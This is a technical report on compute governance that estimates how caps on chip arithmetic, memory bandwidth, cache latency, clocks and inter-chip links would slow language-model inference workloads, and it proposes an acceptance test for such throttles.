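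Slower attention lengthens only part of each pass. *FlashMLA-ETAP* reports that attention takes about 30% of a decode pass in DeepSeek-V3 with 16 sequences of 16,000 tokens. If attention took the same share on an uncapped chip, slowing it 5.5-fold would make the whole pass 2.35 times as long, even with no other slowdown. Attention's share rises with batch size and context length. When Zhang and colleagues switched attention on the H20 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, throughput rose by 16.9% with 56 requests per chip but hardly changed with small batches.

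Developers can also reduce the arithmetic that attention requires. DeepSeek's later models do this with sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens to compute each new one. The remaining work is still intensive. DeepSeek reports up to 410 TFLOP/s for its sparse decode program, more than the H20's peak in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

Another variant, grouped latent attention, divides the stored list so that two chips can each read half. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) reports that attention over 131,072 tokens took 55 microseconds with this method on two H100s, compared with 81 for DeepSeek's version. With two new tokens per pass, it reached 700 TFLOP/s and 3.03 TB/s on one H100. Like DeepSeek's version, it uses most of the chip's arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth, so an operator limited by arithmetic could not remove that limit by adopting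 it.

An arithmetic limit stated in FLOP/s may also leave out some of attention's arithmetic. Data-sheet ratings count matrix operations, but attention also needs exponentials, which separate units on the chip compute. Nvidia doubled the speed of key instructions in those units for its GB300. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) credits this change for faster attention in a test with 128,000-token prompts. The GB300 system produced 1.53 times as many tokens per chip as the GB200 in that test.

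### Speculative decoding

The gain from speculative decoding depends on how many drafted tokens the large model accepts in each pass. Suppose the draft contains four tokens, and each has an 80% chance of being right if those before it were. The first counts 80% of the time, the second 64%, the third 51% and the fourth 41%. The large model also supplies one correct token of its own in every pass. The average yield is therefore:

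1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 ≈ 3.4 tokens per pass

These odds are realistic. The formula gives 2.95 tokens kept per pass, and Zhang and colleagues measured 2.9 to 3.3 when DeepSeek-R1 checked four tokens per pass, three of them drafted.

Each sequence puts five tokens through the model instead of one, so the arithmetic rises fivefold while the chip still reads the weights once. With a batch of 16 and 16-bit weights, the intensity rises from 16 to 80 operations per byte. On a chip with the H100's ridge point of 295, the pass takes no longer, so the full 3.4-fold gain remains. On a chip with the H20's ridge point of 37, the arithmetic takes 2.2 times as long as reading the weights, which reduces the gain to about 1.6-fold. The table gives the gain over ordinary decode on the same chip, ignoring the KV cache and the time spent drafting.

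| Sequences in the batch | Gain at ridge point 295 | Gain at ridge point 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 128 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

A cap on arithmetic throughput thus removes the idle capacity that speculative decoding uses. At batch 16, the cap would roughly halve the speed of each stream that uses speculative decoding, but it would not slow ordinary decoding. A regulator who tested the cap with speculative decoding switched off would miss this slowdown.

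The operator can recover a little of the gain by drafting fewer tokens. At batch 16 and a ridge point of 37, drafting two tokens gives a 1.9-fold gain, which is better than drafting four. At batch 32, drafting one token still gives a slight gain. With up to seven sequences, the low ridge point does not reduce the gain, so someone who wants a single agent to run as fast as possible can keep the whole benefit under the cap by using a small batch.

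The effect of including the KV cache depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, checking five tokens at once raises attention's intensity from 4 to 20 operations per byte, which is still below the ridge point of 37. At long contexts, speculative decoding therefore also saves cache reads, and the cap does not remove this saving. With latent attention, checking even two tokens raises the intensity to 484. Arithmetic then limits attention on an H800 as well, and each additional draft token makes attention slower.

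With mixture-of-experts models, speculative decoding requires reading more weights from memory. If five tokens chose their experts independently, the chip would have to read about 38 of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts in each layer, instead of 8 for one token. The method still works well in practice, probably because neighboring tokens share some experts and because each pass has fixed delays that extra tokens don't lengthen. LMSYS reports a roughly fourfold speedup for one request to DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H20s, but only a 2.1- to 2.5-fold speedup at the largest batches tested. On the H200, which has far more arithmetic throughput, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Speculative Decoding* found that the method let each chip produce 95% more tokens at the same speed per user.

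### Language models that generate by diffusion

A diffusion language model starts with a block of placeholder or random tokens and revises the whole block in each pass until the text is finished, instead of writing tokens in order. Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the only current trend in language models that raises demand only for arithmetic. They treat memory bandwidth as a main bottleneck for every other trend they consider, including mixture-of-experts models and long contexts.

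Suppose a dense model with 16-bit weights generates a block of 256 tokens by revising it in 64 passes. This averages four tokens per pass, but each pass processes all 256, so the arithmetic intensity is 256 operations per byte for a single user. On a chip with a ridge point of 295 operations per byte, each pass takes no longer than reading the weights, and the model generates text four times as fast as one that produces one token per pass. If the ridge point is 37, each pass takes 6.9 times as long, and the model runs at 58% of the one-token model's speed.

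This is the clearest case in which a FLOP/s cap would restrict per-stream speed. Serving one user at a time would not help, because the block acts as a large batch. A smaller block might help. With 32 tokens revised in eight passes, the intensity is 32, and the fourfold advantage remains under the cap. Whether the text would be as good depends on the model.

Diffusion is standard for generating images but still uncommon for text in 2026. The start-up Inception has sold diffusion language models called Mercury since 2025, and Google demonstrated an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, the same year. Ma and Patterson still call the method novel, and their example of its output is an image. Slowing diffusion models with a cap on arithmetic would therefore affect little of today's text generation. The cap would also give developers a reason to stay with conventional models, which it would slow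 less.

### Sorting workloads by their response to a cap

The next table shows estimates of how much longer each workload would take if arithmetic throughput were cut 6.7-fold. The figures for latent attention come from the H800 and the H20, and the figures for speculative decoding and diffusion come from comparing ridge points of 295 and 37. The rest are for an H100 with only its arithmetic throughput capped.

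| Effect of the cap | Workload | Time after the cut, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion, or nearly | Prefill of a long prompt with no stored cache, dense model | 6.7 |
| In proportion, or nearly | Latent attention with all heads on one chip | 5.5 |
| In proportion, or nearly | Diffusion with blocks of 256 tokens | 6.9 |
| In part | Expert multiplications in a busy service, 4,000 tokens per pass | 2.8 |
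| In part | Speculative decoding with 16 sequences | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| In part | Median coding-agent step with a stored cache | 1.2 |
| Hardly at all | Ordinary decode of a dense model, up to 44 sequences | 1.0 |
| Hardly at all | Decode with grouped-query attention and 8,192 tokens of context | up to 1.07 |
| Hardly at all | Speculative decoding with up to seven sequences | 1.0 |

A milder cap would move several workloads into the last group. Halving the H100's arithmetic rate would lower its ridge point only to 148. Speculative decoding with 16 sequences would run at full speed, and the median agent step would take about 3% longer, but prefill without a stored cache would take twice as long.

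## Choosing which parts of the chip to throttle

The slowest resource sets the minimum time for a pass, so cutting one resource by a factor of s can slow a workload not at all, by a factor of s, or by something in between. To guarantee a slowdown of s for every workload, a throttle has to cut by at least s every resource that could be the limit.

### Halving the speed of Llama-3.1-8B

Suppose a regulator wants an H100 to run Llama-3.1-8B at half speed. The table gives the minimum pass time in milliseconds under three caps, assuming 16-bit weights and perfect overlap.

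| Workload | No cap | Arithmetic halved | Bandwidth halved | Both halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 sequence of 2,048 tokens | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Prefill, 200 tokens | 4.8 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Prefill, 400 tokens | 6.5 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Prefill, 2,048 tokens | 33.3 | 66.5 | 33.3 | 66.5 |

Only halving both memory bandwidth and arithmetic throughput doubles the time of every pass. Halving bandwidth alone doubles the time of single-user decode but leaves long-prompt prefill unchanged, and halving arithmetic throughput alone does the opposite. Prompts of a few hundred tokens are close to the ridge point, so either cut slows them at least partly.

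Each request includes both prompt processing and reply generation. With a 2,048-token prompt and a 20-token reply, halving arithmetic throughput increases the total time by 25%, halving memory bandwidth increases it by 75%, and halving both doubles it.

A joint cap that halves both memory bandwidth and arithmetic throughput doubles the time the chip spends on its own work, however much the software overlaps memory transfers with arithmetic. It does not lengthen the time the chip spends waiting for the CPU or for other chips. It also leaves the ridge point at 295 operations per byte, so speculative decoding can still use idle arithmetic capacity.

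Cutting a resource that is not the main limit usually still slows a pass somewhat, because its kernels do not all have the same limit. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) simulated BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, on eight H100s. With 40% less memory bandwidth, prefill of two 1,024-token prompts took 17% longer. With half the cores, decode of 64 sequences took 22% longer. The roofline bound predicts no slowdown in either case, but both slowdowns are far smaller than the same cut to the limiting resource would cause.

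A bandwidth cut can also slow decode by less than the size of the cut, even though decode is where it should work best. Atmer and colleagues simulated an accelerator in which raising the bandwidth fourfold, from 2,048 to 8,192 GB/s, made decode at most about three times as fast. The reverse cut would therefore slow decode by a factor of about three at most.

Zhang, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured a more extreme case in *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance*. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, for one user on Google's Pixel 7 phone. With the phone's GPU at 848 MHz, lowering the memory clock from 3,172 to 2,028 MHz left the time per token at about 118 milliseconds. In another test, letting the GPU clock fall from 848 to an average of 424 MHz raised the time per token from 127 to 215 milliseconds. The GPU's speed, rather than the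 memory's, was the main limit on this phone, even in single-user decode.

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) similarly found that theoretical arithmetic performance predicts a chip's speed more precisely when combined with limits on other features of the design. The range of possible performance was up to 42.4 times narrower than with arithmetic performance alone.

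### Ten cuts to a simulated A100

The most detailed test of individual throttles is the simulation that Ma and Forzani published with two colleagues at Princeton in July 2026. They modeled an A100 in AccelSim, a program that simulates each clock cycle of a GPU, and ran two matrix multiplications typical of language models. The decode kernel multiplies the weights by 128 rows of data, one for each sequence in a batch. The prefill kernel multiplies them by 4,096 rows, one for each token of a prompt.

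They then cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal value, or made one latency (the delay between a request for data and its arrival) eight times as long. They defined performance as the inverse of running time, so a loss of 80% means the kernel took five times as long. If running time rose by the full factor of eight, the loss would be 87.5%.

| Resource cut to one eighth, or latency raised eightfold | Prefill performance lost | Decode performance lost |
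|---|---|---|
| Clock of the on-chip network | 87% | 59% |
| L2 clock | 70% | 30% |
| DRAM clock | 60% | 68% |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% |
| DRAM latency | 12% | 36% |
| Shared memory ports | 63% | 17% |
| L2 response rate | 66% | 19% |
| DRAM width | 34% | 51% |
| L2 sets | 71% | 1% |
| L2 associativity | 80% | 3% |

No single cut reached 80% in both phases. Slowing one of the three clocks came closest to affecting both, because it slows everything in that clock's part of the chip. Slowing the on-chip network, which carries all the cores' data, slowed prefill by nearly the full factor of eight.

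Extra L2 latency hardly affects prefill, because a core has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits for data. In decode, the cores run out of work, so the delay adds to the running time.

Shrinking the L2 cache, by contrast, slows prefill more than decode. The cache consists of sets, and each memory address belongs to one set. The number of slots, or ways, in a set is the cache's associativity. Removing ways or sets makes the cache smaller, so during prefill it discards shared blocks that the cores then have to fetch again from DRAM. Decode loses almost nothing because it rarely reuses cached data.

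*A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast for GPT-3. With eight prompts of 32,000 tokens, shrinking the L2 cache 16-fold raised DRAM accesses by up to four times in prefill but left them largely unchanged in decode.

A moderate cut in cache size may have little effect even on prefill. Atmer and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which enlarging the shared cache from 10 to 40 MB improved prefill by only 11%. The Princeton cut went further, reducing an A100's L2 cache from 40 MB to 5 MB. Ma and Forzani also describe the effect as having a threshold, which would make this kind of throttle hard to set to an intermediate speed.

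The other bandwidth cuts act on different parts of the path to the arithmetic units. A lower L2 response rate limits how often the cache can send data to the cores. Fewer shared memory ports limit how many of a core's 32 memory banks can supply data in the same cycle. Both mainly slow prefill, which needs a constant supply of operands to keep the arithmetic units busy. Narrowing the DRAM connection reduces the data that arrives in each memory cycle, which affects decode more than prefill.

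### Between decode and prefill

Ma and Forzani also varied the number of rows from 128 to 4,096, using a matrix shape based on the open model Mixtral-8x7B. L2 latency was the most effective throttle with few rows, but cache size, L2 response rate and shared memory ports became more effective as the number of rows rose from 512 to 1,024.

Services often process part of a new prompt in the same pass as ongoing decode, so a pass can have any number of rows in this range. Near the crossover, a throttle designed for either phase has only part of its full effect.

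The roofline bound, calculated from the A100's rated speeds, puts the point where arithmetic replaces memory as the limit at roughly 160 to 215 rows for this matrix shape, depending on the version of the chip. The crossover comes at a higher row count, so a regulator who switched throttles at the calculated ridge point would switch too early.

The team then tested pairs of cuts, each deep enough to roughly halve performance on its own. If their effects were independent, two cuts together would leave about a quarter of the original performance. Most pairs left more, because once one resource is the clear limit, cutting another reduces performance only slightly more.

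A few pairs had a larger combined effect. In prefill, removing L2 ways sends more requests to DRAM, so raising DRAM latency or slowing the DRAM clock at the same time caused an extra slowdown. In decode, a narrower DRAM connection and a slower DRAM clock reinforced each other because both reduce the same bandwidth. Combining either of them with higher DRAM latency had less effect, possibly because the delay spread the requests out and reduced the peak demand on memory.

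For a joint cap, the most useful pairs of changes slow both phases. Raising L2 latency eightfold and cutting the number of L2 ways eightfold would together reduce the performance of each of the two kernels by about 80%, if the two changes do not interfere.

### What the throttles would cost to build

Ma and Forzani designed circuits for four of the ten throttles. They left out the clocks because these affect all kinds of software. They rejected cutting the number of sets because performance did not fall steadily as the number decreased. Changing the number of sets also changes which addresses share a set, and some settings put too many addresses in the same one.

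The table lists how many flip-flops each circuit adds. A flip-flop stores one bit and takes a few dozen transistors, so even the largest total is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

| Throttle | How it works | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|
| L2 associativity | A mask stops the cache from placing new data in some ways | 5,120 |
| L2 latency | A buffer holds each request for a set number of cycles | 10,680 |
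| L2 response rate | A counter releases at most one response per interval | 10,400 |
| Shared memory ports | Extra logic makes several banks take turns | None |

All four can change their setting within one clock cycle, but the effect takes longer to settle. Prefill reached its new speed after about 5,000 cycles with fewer shared memory ports and after 5,000 to 7,000 with a lower L2 response rate. Masking ways took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the masked ways remains usable until new data has replaced the working set. At the A100's clock of 1,410 MHz that is 57 microseconds. (The paper's figure of 50 milliseconds appears to be a slip.)

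The hardware estimate for the L2 latency throttle is probably too low. It includes a one-request buffer in each of the 40 cache banks, where a request can be delayed by up to 1,600 cycles. If each bank handled only one request at a time, the whole cache could deliver only about 4.5 GB/s at the maximum delay, even with 128 bytes per request. That would nearly stop prefill, but in the simulation prefill slowed by only 3%. A circuit that matched the simulation would need a much larger buffer to hold many delayed requests at once.

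### How far the results apply to real chips

Cutting the DRAM width to an eighth should make a bandwidth-limited kernel take eight times as long, but decode took only 2.04 times as long. Ma and Forzani do not explain the difference, but the kernel had probably left most of the original bandwidth unused. After the cut, it moved the same data in 2.04 times the original time with an eighth of the bandwidth, so it had needed at most 2.04 ÷ 8, or about 26%, of the original bandwidth.

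Cache latency explains much of the unused bandwidth. Decode time rose steadily with L2 latency, reaching five times its original value when the latency was eight times the original. If f is the share of the original running time spent waiting for the L2 cache, then 1 + 7f = 5, and f is 57%.

Well-tuned software leaves much less bandwidth unused. Recasens and colleagues measured average bandwidth use near 80% during decode, and Han and colleagues report that decode stayed near peak bandwidth in their profile of GPT-3. On such a system, a DRAM cut would probably slow decode by much more than 51%, and extra L2 latency would probably slow it by less than 80%. The H100 that used 27% of its bandwidth with basic software was closer to the simulated case.

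For prefill, the simulated loss from the DRAM cut may be too high. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) measured prefill on a real A100 with four models of 4 to 32 billion weights. With 4,000-token prompts, about 97% of the memory bandwidth was idle on average. The calculation seems to leave out intermediate results, but even three times the counted traffic would fit within an eighth of the bandwidth. However, Han and colleagues found that prefill briefly reaches peak bandwidth, and a deep cut would lengthen those bursts.

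Ma and Forzani extended their results from single kernels to whole passes by adding up the simulated times of the main operations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The throttles had similar effects on all three. Attention during decode was far less sensitive to L2 latency than the other operations, but this hardly affected the totals because attention took only a small part of the time.

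That would not hold for faster software or longer contexts. The decode test used 128 sequences averaging about 2,048 tokens. For that batch, Llama-3-70B would have 86 GB of cache and 141 GB of 16-bit weights, so attention would take more than a third of a bandwidth-limited pass. With contexts of 16,000 tokens, attention would take most of the pass, and an L2 latency throttle would lose much of its effect.

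The evidence from DeepSeek-V3 is even weaker because the simulation had no program for latent attention, so the team estimated its time by assuming that memory bandwidth limits it. DeepSeek's measurements on the H800 show that arithmetic throughput can be the limit instead.

The A100 dates from 2020, and later chips have more arithmetic throughput relative to their memory bandwidth. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Nvidia's 16-bit arithmetic rate grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while memory bandwidth grew about fourfold. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-center chips have also had a unit that fetches blocks of data in the background, which may hide some of the added cache delay. Ma and Forzani expect the same throttles to work on newer chips because data still passes through the L2 cache and shared memory, but they acknowledge the size and ranking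 of the effects may change. Their tests on a physical A100 measured how busy its parts were but did not measure how it responded to a throttle.

### Comparing four ways to throttle

The simplest way to cut arithmetic is to disable cores. Ma and Forzani compared this with their four memory throttles on six ordinary GPU programs, including scientific computing and graphics. Disabling cores slowed prefill and nearly all six programs. The memory throttles slowed the programs much less than they slowed the language-model kernels, except that one scientific program also depended on shared memory ports.

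Disabling cores can reduce bandwidth as well as arithmetic throughput, because a chip needs many cores to request data fast enough to use its full bandwidth. Han and colleagues found that 19% of the cores were enough to reach 80% of peak bandwidth on the A6000, a workstation GPU, but that the B200 needed 48.6%. If bandwidth falls in proportion below that point, a B200 with an eighth of its cores would have only about a fifth of its bandwidth. Disabling most of the cores on a new chip therefore comes close to capping both arithmetic and bandwidth.

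Disabling half of a GPU's cores slows decode by much less than half. *Nexus* (2025) tested decode on different shares of a GPU's cores and found that above 50%, each further 10% of the cores improved speed by less than 3%. Software can already divide a GPU's cores between jobs, but *Towards High-Goodput LLM Serving with Prefill-decode Multiplexing* (2025) notes that existing techniques do not divide memory bandwidth.

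Slowing the arithmetic units without disabling cores would require redesigning the logic inside each core. Ansari describes a different approach, in which small security blocks spread across the chip deduct each authorized computation from an allowance. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. An allowance that refilled at a fixed rate would act as a speed limit, but no one has built a working prototype.

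Some chips already have a suitable control for **DRAM bandwidth**. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) tested two of Nvidia's Jetson Orin boards, small computers for robots and other devices. An administrator can lock their memory clock at any of four speeds, and a change takes about 8 milliseconds. *JExplore* (2025) ran each of two models on a Jetson Orin with 200 random combinations of settings. The lowest memory clock slowed inference more than any other hardware setting.

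A data-center chip could instead limit how often its memory controller returns data. The circuit could resemble the limiter for L2 responses, which Ma and Forzani say designers could adapt to other buffers. This limit would also slow scientific programs that read large amounts of data. The limiter's location on the chip also matters. Han and colleagues propose a chip that would run decode on small processors inside the memory stacks and prefill on the GPU's cores. Decode would bypass the L2 cache, so only a limit inside the memory stacks could slow it.

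Increasing L2 latency is the most selective way to throttle decode. In the simulation, it left nearly every other measure of chip activity at its normal level. But it does not slow prefill, and it has less effect on attention at long contexts.

Slowing **all clocks together**, including the memory clock, comes closest to guaranteeing the target, but it slows every program on the chip. The patent *System and method to manage power throttling* describes one way to do this, using a circuit that removes some of the pulses from a clock signal. Removing every second pulse would halve the speed of whatever the clock drives. DRAM must refresh its contents on a fixed schedule, so limiting the rate of memory requests may be easier than slowing the memory clock.

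How much a clock cap slows the chip depends on the speed at which the chip actually runs, which can be below its maximum. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* reports that with a 600 W power limit, an H200's core clock ran at only 1,500 to 1,600 MHz during the matrix multiplications of prefill, below its maximum of 1,980 MHz. Capping the clock at 990 MHz, half the maximum, would therefore slow those multiplications by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 rather than 2. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports the same behavior on a Jetson board, which lowered its clock in prefill to save power and kept it higher in decode.

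| Throttle | What it slows | What it can leave fast | Effect on other programs | How to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Prefill and very large decode batches | Decode with small batches | Severe if it disables cores | Disable cores, or redesign them |
| DRAM bandwidth | Decode, especially with efficient software | Prefill of long prompts | Slows programs that read a lot of data | Lower memory clock, or a limiter in the memory controller |
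| L2 latency | Multiplication by the weights in decode | Prefill, and attention at long contexts | Small in the programs tested | Delay buffers in the cache |
| All clocks | All work on the chip | Waiting for the CPU or other chips | Slows them all | Existing clock controls, plus a memory limit |

A regulator who needs a guaranteed slowdown should cap arithmetic and DRAM bandwidth together, or slow all the clocks. Cache throttles could supplement a joint cap but not yet replace it. They would spare other software, which is useful on a shared machine, but the evidence for them comes from one simulated chip, and throttling L2 latency has a known weakness at long contexts.

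### An acceptance test

Before relying on a throttle, a regulator can run the same set of workloads with and without it. The set should cover prefill, decode and passes that combine them, at several batch sizes and context lengths. For a target of half speed, every workload must take at least twice as long with the throttle. An average slowdown of that size is not enough, because an operator can choose the workload that the throttle slows least.

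The table shows part of such a grid for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100. It gives the calculated slowdown if the throttle halves only arithmetic or only memory bandwidth, under the same assumptions as before. Halving both gives a slowdown of 2.0 in every row.

| Workload | Arithmetic halved | Bandwidth halved | Fault the row can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 sequence of 2,048 tokens | 1.0 | 2.0 | An arithmetic cap that does not slow a single user |
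| Decode, 1 sequence of 131,072 tokens | 1.0 | 2.0 | A cache throttle that hardly slows attention |
| Decode, 512 sequences of 256 tokens | 1.7 | 2.0 | An arithmetic cap that is only partly effective |
| Decode, 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens | 2.0 | 1.8 | A bandwidth cap that fails at very large batches |
| Decode, 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, with 1,024 prompt tokens in the same pass | 2.0 | 1.6 | A throttle designed for only one phase |
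| Prefill, 2,048 tokens | 2.0 | 1.0 | A bandwidth cap that does not slow long prompts |

Testing at only one batch size can make either faulty cap appear to work. With a single sequence, the bandwidth cap passes at every context length. With 1,024 short sequences, the arithmetic cap passes, although it does nothing to slow an operator who serves one user. The Princeton results could mislead in the same way. Raising L2 latency eightfold made the kernel five times slower at 128 rows, far more than a half-speed target requires, but barely slowed it at 4,096 rows.

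The grid should also include a mixture-of-experts model, a model with latent attention, and runs with speculative decoding, because an arithmetic cap starts to slow each of them at a different batch size.

For each workload, the tester should compare the fastest result on the throttled chip with the fastest on the unthrottled one, because an operator would adjust the software after the throttle took effect, for instance by changing the batch size or the way the program divides its matrices. These settings can differ between the two runs, but the model, the number of users and the length of their texts should stay the same.

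The tester should time prefill and decode separately, since a long reply can make it hard to notice that prefill has not slowed at all. The tester should start timing only after the new setting has taken effect, and should log the actual core and memory clocks. Repeated runs show how much the measurements normally vary, which the tester can use to set a tolerance. With a tolerance of a few percent, the bandwidth cap would still fail in the row with 1,024 sequences, where it falls 10% short of the target.

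If the rule is also meant to spare other software, the grid needs a second group of programs, such as scientific simulations and graphics, with a maximum allowed slowdown instead of a minimum required one. Slowing all the clocks would fail that part of the test, as intended, because it would slow these programs too.

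## Memory capacity, links between chips and on-chip memory

Arithmetic throughput and DRAM bandwidth together limit what one chip can do with the memory attached to it. An operator can still decide how many sequences to keep on the chip, how many chips to link, and whether to use chips without DRAM. Those decisions depend on memory capacity, the links between chips, and the memory on the processor die.

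### How capacity limits the batch

A chip's memory has to hold the weights and one KV cache per sequence, so the largest batch is:

batch ≤ (memory capacity − weights) ÷ cache per sequence

At 16 bits per number, Llama-3.1-8B's weights take up 16.06 GB and the cache for each 8,192-token sequence takes up 1.07 GB. The table gives the roofline speeds, in tokens per second, for a chip with the H100's memory bandwidth at each of four memory capacities.

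| Memory capacity | Largest batch | Chip throughput at that batch | Per-stream speed at that batch | Per-stream speed with one sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 7 | 990 | 142 | 196 |
| 40 GB | 22 | 1,860 | 84 | 196 |
| 80 GB | 59 | 2,490 | 42 | 196 |
| 141 GB | 116 | 2,760 | 24 | 196 |

Halving the H100's memory capacity lowers its throughput by 25% and leaves the maximum per-stream speed unchanged. Throughput falls much more steeply as capacity approaches the size of the weights. A capacity limit therefore restricts how many agents a chip can run, but not the maximum speed of each agent. An operator could undo the limit by compressing the weights and the cache. If both shrink to a quarter of their size, a chip with a quarter of the memory holds as many sequences as before.

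The amount of memory a model needs also depends on its form of attention. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama-3-405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion weights, needs 409 GB for one user with a 128K context and 1,385 GB for 32 such users. DeepSeek-V3 needs 629 GB for one user but only 762 GB for 32, because latent attention keeps its cache small. These figures assume 8-bit weights and are in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than ordinary ones.

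### Arithmetic per byte and per gigabyte

*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* describes each chip by two ratios. The first is the arithmetic rate divided by memory bandwidth, which is called the ridge point. The second is the arithmetic rate divided by memory capacity, which determines how much arithmetic throughput an operator gets when it buys enough chips to hold a model in memory.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Operations per byte | TFLOP/s per GB |
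|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 591 | 12.4 |
| H200 | 141 | 412 | 7.0 |
| RTX Spark | 128 | 833 | 0.98 |
| Skymizer HTX-301 (eight-chip card) | 512 | 36 | 0.06 |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 0.23 | 9 | 817 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 6 | 2,841 |

The first ratio uses the 8-bit arithmetic rate where the maker publishes one, and the second uses the 16-bit rate. The H20's ratios, calculated the same way, are 74 and 1.5. The WSE-3's ratios are probably double what they should be, because *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists the chip's peak rate as assuming sparsity.

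The paper argues for the HTX-301, a card with cheap, slow memory, and acknowledges help from employees of the card's maker, so its cost comparisons need some caution. The hardware ratios are easier to check. DeepSeek-R1 with 4-bit weights occupies about 400 GB. The smallest suitable GPU server has eight H100s, which together perform about 7,900 TFLOP/s. One HTX-301 card could hold the same model but performs only 29 TFLOP/s, a fifth of an H20's rate. The paper estimates that the card would generate about 16 tokens per second for one user. A cap on arithmetic throughput would have to be far lower than any considered so far to stop that card.

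Memory capacity also affects whether arithmetic can become the limit. Counting only multiplications by the weights, the paper estimates that H100s serving DeepSeek-R1 would need about 4,700 simultaneous users to keep their arithmetic units busy. It also estimates that an eight-GPU server can hold at most about 2,200 sequences of 32K tokens, which seems about ten times too high. The server has 240 GB left after the weights, and the capacity figures from Davies and colleagues imply about 1.1 GB of cache per sequence, so it has room for roughly 210. Even after a 6.7-fold cut in arithmetic throughput, the threshold would be about 700 users, so memory would still limit these multiplications. Reducing memory capacity keeps batches small, which makes a cap on arithmetic less effective.

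### Splitting a model across chips

Operators have two main ways to divide a model among chips. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its result to the next. The chips work on a given token one after another, so a single stream gets no faster. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer, and all the chips read their slices at the same time. Their bandwidth then adds up for a single stream, but they have to combine their partial results several times in each layer before any of them can continue. With n chips, the bound for a decode pass becomes:

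pass time ≥ bytes ÷ (n × memory bandwidth) + exchanges × delay per exchange

Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, so Llama-3-405B, which has 126 layers, requires 378 exchanges per token. Each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in small groups of chips and 1.5 microseconds in groups of more than 16. The weights and a 4K cache come to 406 GB. Each chip reads 4 TB/s, which the study's results imply is in binary units, or 4.4 trillion bytes per second. The formula reproduces the study's speeds and also gives the effect of a cap that halved each chip's bandwidth.

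| Chips | Time to read memory | Time for exchanges | Tokens per second | Tokens per second at half bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.5 ms | 0.08 ms | 86 | 43 |
| 32 | 2.9 ms | 0.57 ms | 290 | 158 |
| 128 | 0.72 ms | 0.57 ms | 776 | 498 |

Sixteen times as many chips make the stream nine times as fast. With more chips than that, the delay from exchanges between chips becomes the main constraint, and it would limit the stream to about 1,760 tokens per second even with an unlimited number of chips.

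A bandwidth cap on each chip does little to slow an operator who can buy more chips. Under the cap, eight chips fall from 86 to 43 tokens per second, but 16 chips would reach about 83, even with the longer delay. The cap raises the cost of a fast stream more than it lowers the speed an operator can reach. To limit speed, a rule would also have to restrict how many chips can work on one token or how quickly they can exchange results. Holding this model to 100 tokens per second on any number of chips would require a delay of at least 26 microseconds per exchange. A model with fewer layers would need fewer exchanges and could run faster with the same delay.

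Delays in existing systems can be that long. Liu's figures for 16 H20s imply up to 35 microseconds per exchange. At 35 microseconds per exchange, Llama-3-405B would run at 62 tokens per second on 32 chips, slower than on eight chips with fast links.

### Why delay matters more than link bandwidth

The time to send a message is a fixed delay plus the message's size divided by the link's bandwidth. During decode, the chips exchange one list of numbers per token. For Llama-3-405B, the list has 16,384 numbers, or 33 kilobytes at 16 bits each. An NVLink connection at 900 GB/s transfers the list in 0.04 microseconds, while the fixed delay is 1.5 microseconds. Reducing the bandwidth to 400 GB/s, as Nvidia did for the H800, would raise the transfer time to 0.08 microseconds and leave the total almost unchanged.

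Link bandwidth starts to matter when messages are large. At 900 GB/s, the transfer takes as long as the delay once a message carries the data for about 41 tokens. Prefill of a 2,048-token prompt produces 67-megabyte messages, which take 75 microseconds on the faster link and 168 on the slower one. A limit on link bandwidth therefore slows training, prefill and large batches but hardly affects single-stream decode.

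Ma and Patterson explain that designers built AI networks for training and favored high bandwidth over low delay, because inference usually fit on one chip before language models. Decode now sends frequent small messages across many chips. They recommend networks with fewer hops between chips, and switches that add up the partial results passing through them. Both changes would make it easier to overcome a memory bandwidth limit by adding chips.

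Delays inside the chips can also leave much of the added bandwidth unused. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) considers a server with eight B200s, which together read 64 TB/s from memory. GLM-5, an open mixture-of-experts model, needs 42 GB of weights per token at 8 bits, so memory bandwidth would allow about 1,520 tokens per second. The best conventional software in the comparison reached 136 tokens per second at 8 bits. TileRT, which runs the whole decode phase as one continuous kernel, reached 494 on such a server, with one user at a time. Halving the memory bandwidth would lower the limit to 760, still above the fastest measured speed.

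### The LIMINAL study

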